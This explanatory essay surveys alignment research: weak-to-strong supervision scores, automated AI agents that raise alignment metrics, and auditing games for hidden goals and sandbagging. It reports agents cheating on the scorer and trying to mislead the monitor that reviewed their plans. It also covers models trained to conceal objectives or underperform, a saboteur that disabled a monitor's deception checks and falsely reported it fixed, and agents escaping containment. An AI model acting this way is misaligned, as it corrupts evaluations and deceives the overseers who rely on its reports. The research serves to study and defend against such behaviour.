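Experiments with people are slow, and each one needs new participants. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. The team, at OpenAI, followed three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It makes mistakes, and its accuracy is the *weak performance*.
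2. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels. Its accuracy is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. This is the *strong ceiling*.

The result is a single number, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

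Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 72%, and the copy trained on correct answers gets 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points between the small model and the copy, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that does no better than the small model scores 0, and one that matches the copy scores 1. Mallen and colleagues used a score of the same form for their probes.

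Readers can't tell from the PGR how large the gap was. If the small model had scored 78% instead of 60%, one extra point would have raised the PGR by 0.5, even if that point came from measurement error.

Training rewards the student for copying its supervisor's mistakes, so it isn't obvious that the student should do better than the supervisor. But a large model may have already learned to tell good answers from bad ones, so the labels may only need to show it what the task is. The student resembles the reporter in the diamond vault, which could learn either to tell the truth or to predict what its human supervisors would say.

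### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, by a margin that depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
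| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the human choices |

The last task is part of how developers build reward functions from human feedback, so it is the closest of the three to the original worry. It also had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

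They also found that students began to learn their supervisors' mistakes if training went on too long. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions, but finding that moment required knowing the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on the student's errors that depend on the quality of the weak model, and also warns against training the student too long on weak labels.

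The models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the differences Burns and colleagues listed between their experiment and the real problem are still relevant. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. Nobody had trained the GPT-4 models to predict the mistakes of a small language model, and the larger students copied fewer of those mistakes than the smaller ones did. A superhuman model might copy its human supervisors' mistakes much more easily, which would make the 2023 results too optimistic.

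The other difference is that the students had probably read examples of people doing similar tasks well. A superhuman model may have abilities that nobody has ever demonstrated in writing, which could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this by using AlexNet, an older and weaker image model, to supervise image models that had learned without any labels. The supervised models still did much better than AlexNet. The researchers also suggested checking the whole analogy by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models.

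Calculating the PGR also requires correct answers, so researchers can use it only on tasks that somebody can already judge. A high score is evidence about superhuman systems only if the same method would also work on tasks where nobody has the answers.

### Nine AI agents try to raise the score

A computer can calculate the PGR without human help, so AI agents can try to raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported giving this job to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion.

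The researchers prepared three tasks: choosing the better of two chatbot answers, judging solutions to maths problems, and judging computer code. The agents worked on the chatbot task, whose test included questions from collections not used in the training data. The researchers set aside the maths and code tasks to see whether the agents' methods would also work on them.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then each agent got its own workspace, a forum for sharing results with the others, and access to a server that scored its attempts. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 total hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

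The researchers gave each agent a different but vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas, and reached almost three times the human score. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before running a full experiment.

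One method checks the supervisor's labels against the student's internal representations of the training examples. If the supervisor gives different labels to examples that the student treats as similar, some of those labels are probably wrong. The method combines this with a few other signals, trains on the most trustworthy half of the examples, and gets a PGR of 0.75.

The methods didn't always transfer. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The best human-tuned method had scored about half as much on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

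The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full account by Wen and colleagues, it had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore remains untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't extract a clear enough signal from the larger model, and don't think the failure shows a basic limit.

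### How the agents gamed it

The agents also raised the score in ways unrelated to supervision. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and picked that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others retrained a model from many random starting conditions and kept the result that happened to score highest, or changed individual predictions and used the change in score to work out the correct answers.

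The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on, but none of them had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. But the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so even an agent that didn't cheat was choosing its methods by their test results. The 0.94 on maths is therefore better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents hadn't developed the method on maths problems. Unless submissions were limited very strictly, to around ten in hundreds of hours, the agents rationed their attempts and found the same tricks.

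### Scoring ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the same approach to ten familiar worries, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model, and got a score for the result. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents couldn't use a stronger model's answers as training data, because the small model might just copy a model that was already well behaved.

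For each failure, the researchers picked three to five public tests on which a perfect model would score 1. They measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},$$

where the baseline is the model's score on test b before the agents trained it. They combined the n tests for a failure with a *geometric mean*, which multiplies the results and takes the nth root:

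$$\left(c_1\times c_2\times\cdots\times c_n\right)^{1/n}.$$

The two invented methods below show why the choice matters.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | **0.6** | 0 |
| Method B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

The geometric mean is zero if a method brings no improvement on one of the tests, so an agent can't neglect a difficult test and make up for it on the others, as it could with an ordinary average.

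| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
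| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power-seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to the user's stated belief | 26% |

Sycophancy improved least, perhaps partly because its tests cover factual answers, feedback and personal disputes, and a method had to improve on all of them.

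### Checking for real improvement

A model could do better on the chosen tests without behaving better elsewhere, so Chen and colleagues kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. For deception, the agents worked on tests from the honesty benchmark MASK, and the hidden test was DeceptionBench. The highest-scoring method improved on the untrained model's hidden-test score for all ten failures. When agents worked on only one visible test instead of several, their methods didn't carry over in this way.

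The researchers also used the hidden tests to choose which methods to examine further, so they needed an independent check. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and a judge model grades the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

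To check that training hadn't damaged the models, the researchers rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions. However, each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a method would be rejected only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following scores fell under the best methods for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but this check can't establish that.

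### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted a written idea and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents could test an idea, revise it and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so chance probably raised it somewhat.

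In one of Anthropic's charts, the agents score 85% on deception and the human researchers 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Both methods had the same main idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agents' advantage on deception may have come mostly from being able to experiment.

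Starting the agents from a researcher's proposal didn't help either. They did about as well in those 30 runs as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems like these, but people had already chosen the failures and the tests.

### How often the agents cheated

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a test, and in eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the reported methods came from an attempt that involved cheating.

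The true rate of cheating may be higher than 2.4%, which counts only what the monitor caught. The monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so whatever led the agents to cheat may also have led the monitor to miss it. But the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often openly described their plans to cheat. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

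In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 wrote the data to raise the Petri score, so that score was no longer an independent check. Anthropic's full training presumably also has to do many things that the audit doesn't measure.

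### Choosing the score

Once researchers have reduced a worry to a score, AI agents can cheaply look for ways to improve the score. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. For the August study, people read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate test before deciding whether to use it.

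Automation also makes a flawed score more harmful. MASK, for example, gives a perfect honesty score to a model that refuses every question. Agents that try 150 methods are much more likely to find such a loophole than a person who tries four in a week. Chen and colleagues therefore designed the scoring so that an agent couldn't raise its score by making the model refuse or hedge.

Some worries have no score that automated research could improve. There may be no test for a failure that is new or too rare to appear often in testing. Other failures might show up only after an agent has worked for days, so a team could try far fewer fixes than it can with half-hour training runs. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

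Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, raised a related concern in 2025. He called a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it, and *illegible* if they can't. He argued that leaders will probably hold back a system while a legible problem is plainly unsolved. Solving that problem may therefore lead them to release the system sooner, leaving less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concluded that working on legible problems could have little value or even do harm, and that researchers should work on illegible ones, including by making them legible.

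A problem can be legible without a score, as when a company's directors understand the danger of sabotage without a number for it. But a score makes a problem easier to see, and now it also makes the problem easier to work on with AI agents, so automated research could leave illegible problems further behind. For example, agents can't yet work this way on the AI system Michael Winer wants, which would defer to what its user will later judge to be good, because nobody has written down what the agents should maximise.

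Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting for solutions to the problems they can see. If a company would release its system anyway, fixing those problems prevents some harm without making the release come sooner. Even then, researchers could spend too much of their effort on problems that have a score.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has replied that work people can check may help with work they can't. For example, Anthropic suggests that if agents found a weak-to-strong supervision method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train AI systems to judge vaguer tasks, such as planning a research project. Wen and colleagues add that people who hand well-specified problems to agents will have more time for the vaguer ones.

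The second benefit seems likely if people use the time that way. The first depends on the method continuing to work where nobody can check the answers, and so far results have been mixed even when moving from chatbot answers to code. In a 2026 paper that Chen and colleagues cite, Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice its mistakes.

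Researchers could test Carlsmith's reply with another sandwiching experiment. They could use the best available weak-to-strong method to train an AI system to judge research proposals, keep the experts' opinions hidden until the end, and then measure how often the system agrees with the experts. This would work only for proposals that experts can judge, so it would leave out many of the problems that most concern Dai.

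## Hidden objectives: fixing in advance what would count as success

AI agents can only raise a score for a failure that somebody already knows how to test for. A model might pursue a goal it doesn't reveal, and then its developers wouldn't know which test to write. Researchers call the search for hidden goals and other unintended behaviour *alignment auditing*. If auditors find nothing, the model may be harmless, or the auditors may have missed something.

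How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has a hidden goal, and their audit never accuses an innocent model. If the audit finds a fraction d of hidden goals, then after a clean result the chance that the model has one is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d)+0.9}.$$

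If an audit that detects 90% of hidden goals finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 10% to 1.1%. If the audit detects only 20%, the chance falls only to 8.2%, so the developers have learned very little. They can't measure this detection rate, d, on ordinary models, because nobody knows which of those have hidden goals.

### The blind auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposed testing audits with a game. A red team trains a model to have a known problem. Other teams then search the model without knowing what the problem is, and their answers can be checked against what the red team planted. In the paper's game, the model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four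 teams found the objective.

The teams must not know the hidden objective in advance, because evidence is much easier to recognise once you know the answer. For the same reason, a person can play each game only once. Expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill, so four teams are too few to show whether a particular tool helps.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can play the same game many times, because each copy starts without memory of earlier attempts. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that chats with a model, searches its training data and examines its internal activity. In one example, the agent suspected from the internal activity that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

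The investigator agent found the hidden goal of the model from the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

Another of Anthropic's agents writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has described. Its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, but it had the description to work from. A third agent, which had no description, found seven of ten planted behaviours among a large number of suspicious conversations that a person then had to read.

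Sheshadri and colleagues wanted results from more than a handful of models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which somebody had observed it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, making one version with each of two methods, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

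The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model and made ten guesses, winning if any of them was right. When it could only chat with the model, it won 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tool, which had the model continue a wide variety of plain texts instead of answering a user, raised this to 58.0%.

Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the behaviour. By chatting with the model, the agent identified one model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. It identified another model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16, because that bias appeared only in discussions of specific laws. Tools that revealed something about the model's internals helped in that case, and one of them raised the figure to 14 of 16.

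Other tools misled the agent. One altered a model's internal activity to make the model more honest, but models treated this way often reported faults they didn't have. The agent then investigated those faults, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

### Adding innocent models

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Allowing the agent ten guesses is also generous, and it works as a test only because someone already knows the answer. In a real audit, a developer would have to investigate all ten without knowing whether any was right.

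In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at UK AISI built five models for an auditing game, two that sandbagged and three that did not. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test, which could lead developers to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. To establish the ground truth, the red team gave each sandbagging model a secret password that raised its score on at least one task by 10 percentage points or more. Some of the other models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which might make them look like sandbagging models.

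The researchers set the conditions for winning in advance. The auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both models that were sandbagging and at 50% or less for all three that were not. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

The auditors lost, having judged one of the five models correctly after 160 hours of work. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each model that was not sandbagging, and they recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, and the auditors ran out of time to try it on everything.

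Anthropic's own auditors did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two versions that had not been trained to do so. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the parts that detect deception and reported that the monitor was fixed.

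Petri, the automated tool from the previous section's studies, produced about 2,100 conversations. Sam Bowman, who helps run the company's real audits, then had two hours to reach a verdict. He identified all five models correctly. Petri's summaries and average scores alone revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the tool averaged over thousands of them.

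| Game | Guilty models found | Innocent models accused |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | No innocent models |
| The same model, Anthropic's investigator | In 13% of attempts, or 42% with pooled findings | No innocent models |
| AuditBench | In 35.5% of runs by chatting, 58.0% with the best tool | No innocent models |
| Sandbagging, without training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
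| Sandbagging, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic's pre-deployment audit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

False alarms can make an audit misleading. If auditors really caught half of all sandbaggers but also accused two-thirds of innocent models, an accusation would lower the probability that a model was sandbagging from 10% to 7.7%. Taylor and colleagues warn that their game was too small to estimate such rates.

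Anthropic's perfect result, three saboteurs caught out of three, is also weak evidence, because an audit that catches 37% of saboteurs would do as well about one time in twenty. The saboteurs hadn't learned to hide, either. But even the innocent models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

### Would auditors find a goal that nobody planted?

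Developers want to know whether an audit would find a goal that arose by accident in training. Success rates on planted goals may not answer this, because in AuditBench they depended heavily on the planting method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with one combination of training methods and 22.2% with another, although both sets of models had the same 14 behaviours. On the harder set, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chatting alone. The success rate for a goal that nobody planted could be well outside this range.

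A hidden goal that arose during ordinary training might be harder to find than one researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals, whereas a goal formed over long training might be more spread out. Treutlein and colleagues got some of their saboteur models to incriminate themselves, but suspect that this might work only on models trained artificially, as theirs were. A capable model might also recognise the audit and hide its goal.

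Sandbagging might also be easier to detect in a model that does it for reasons of its own, because the model might write those reasons down where a monitor could read them. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models didn't have to reason in words about when to underperform.

Researchers could learn more by letting goals form during training instead of planting them. They could train many models with a reward that fits several goals, as the CoinRun reward fitted both getting the coin and running to the right. Before the audit, they would record which goal each model had learned by testing it in a revealing situation, such as a level with the coin moved, that the auditors could not access. For comparison, they would train some models with a corrected reward, as controls without the unintended goals, and plant those goals in other models using conversations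 and documents. If auditors found the accidental goals about as often as the planted ones, success on planted goals would be much better evidence that audits can find accidental ones. If they found the accidental goals far less often, developers would know how much to discount that success. The results would still cover only goals that show up in the chosen situation.

Real failures could also serve as test cases. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a newspaper interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company did so because the new model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. As far as anyone has reported, nobody planted these faults. Auditors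 could receive both models without labels and try to work out what had changed. AI agents would suit this job if their training data ended before the news came out. However, a collection of such cases would include only faults that had already been found, which are probably the easier ones to find.

### Carlsmith's definition of a solution

Even an audit that never failed would reveal only what one model is trying to do. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith gives four conditions for solving the whole problem for *superintelligent* AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every mental task. The last column below gives an assessment of each condition, which is not part of his definition.

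| Condition | What it requires | What developers could observe before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No "loss of control", in which AI systems seize power that nobody meant them to have and end up dominating the planet | Warning signs and failed escapes, but not that control will last |
| Benefits | People have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, whether or not they use them | Some, such as new mathematics, but not those that depend on building or testing things in the wider world |
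| Creation | Somebody has built superintelligent AI agents | Mostly, through tests of ability, unless the agents sandbag |
| Elicitation | People can safely get the agents to do the beneficial work they are capable of | Only on tasks where somebody knows how good the best possible work would be |

Carlsmith separates solving the problem from two other ways of not failing. People *avoid* it if they don't build superintelligent agents, as is the case now. They *handle* it if they build such agents and stay in control, but can safely use them only for limited work such as mathematical research. In either case, people could still get the main benefits by other means, for example from large numbers of fast AI systems only a little better than humans. Carlsmith would also accept losing the benefits if safety required it.

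His standard for a solution is lower than the word "solution" suggests. It doesn't require that people be able to safely build even more powerful systems, keep up with reckless competitors, or stay safe permanently. By his definition, a company could solve the alignment problem while someone else's rogue AI was about to take over. He accepts this because the company would then have safe, superintelligent help with the remaining dangers. That makes the definition a reasonable target for research, but people who heard the problem had been solved would probably expect to be safe for longer.

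The sandbagging game shows why Elicitation is hard to test. Taylor and colleagues knew a model was underperforming because they had its password, and they could restore its performance with one correct answer. Developers would have neither a password nor a correct answer if the work were something no person can do.

Safety is even harder to test, because it is a claim about what never happens. Developers also can't always wait until deployment to test it. Carlsmith's loss-of-control scenarios include, at one extreme, an AI system that escapes from a secure laboratory while its developers are still running safety tests.

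### What OpenAI wants to see before training continues

By September 2026 this was no longer just a philosopher's example, because OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions more than once during training and testing. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, like the one UK AISI sketched for debate, but OpenAI calls that goal "an aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI training can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

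According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the documents should cover three kinds of protection:

- *Alignment training.* Developers look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- *Containment.* They isolate the model in several layers, keep attacking those layers to find weaknesses, and store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
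- *Monitoring.* They build monitors that catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

Somebody from outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument, much as the breaker does in the diamond-vault game, and writes a dissenting report that the team has to answer. The senior leaders who review the case include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must begin pausing every run the problem affects. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings.

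This concerns only Carlsmith's first condition, and only for the run in question. A run could pass even if the model had a bad goal, as long as the model stayed contained. OpenAI seems to intend this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security and isolation. A model needs a further safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before its public release. Alignment matters more at each stage.

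This order is sensible because engineers can test a sandbox by attacking it, but nobody can yet check a model's goals so directly. However, containment gives little protection once the model has real work to do, and a monitor for known kinds of misbehaviour may miss a goal that nobody has thought of. The news report gives no figure for how much misbehaviour a monitor must catch. A red team could supply one through an auditing game, by secretly planting misbehaviour in a contained run and counting the alerts.

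Zvi isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but he thinks AI companies would be "miles ahead" of where they are now if OpenAI carried them out in full.

### Designing a success test

Testers need to set a threshold before running a test of this kind. Without the 90% and 50% limits, the auditors in the sandbagging game could have truthfully said that they had at least been suspicious of one of the guilty models, even though they had been more suspicious of an innocent one. Comparing a new model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, also gives a threshold that is hard to adjust later. But if the new model only has to be no worse, it can pass while being just as deceptive as the old one.

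The threshold also determines how large the test must be. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its audit catches at least 90% of hidden goals. If it allows no misses, it needs 29 guilty models, because

$$0.9^{29}\approx 0.047,$$

so an audit that catches only 90% would have less than a 5% chance of finding every one. It also needs enough innocent models to measure false alarms, in a proportion that the auditors don't know. Otherwise they could work out how many models to accuse.

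Someone must know the right answers and keep them from the auditors until the audit is over. After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues tried several more methods, and some looked promising. They don't count this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won, because by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

The testers also have to say what result would count as failure and what they would do about it. An auditor who reports "some concerns" about every model can never be wrong. Failing should have consequences for the developer, such as a delayed release or a paused training run. Otherwise an audit that finds a problem may change nothing. For Carlsmith's Safety condition, a loss of control would come too late to be a useful test result, so the testers have to choose an earlier sign of failure, such as an agent getting past one layer of containment.

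Finally, the testers need a reason to expect the result to carry over to the models they care about. If an audit works on many kinds of planted goal, and on accidental goals in small models, a company might reasonably expect it to work on a new model that is only slightly more capable. The argument is much weaker if the new model is the first that can reliably tell an audit from ordinary use. Treutlein and colleagues suggest training saboteur models to notice an audit and behave well during it, so that auditors can practise on them before they encounter a model that nobody deliberately trained to do this.
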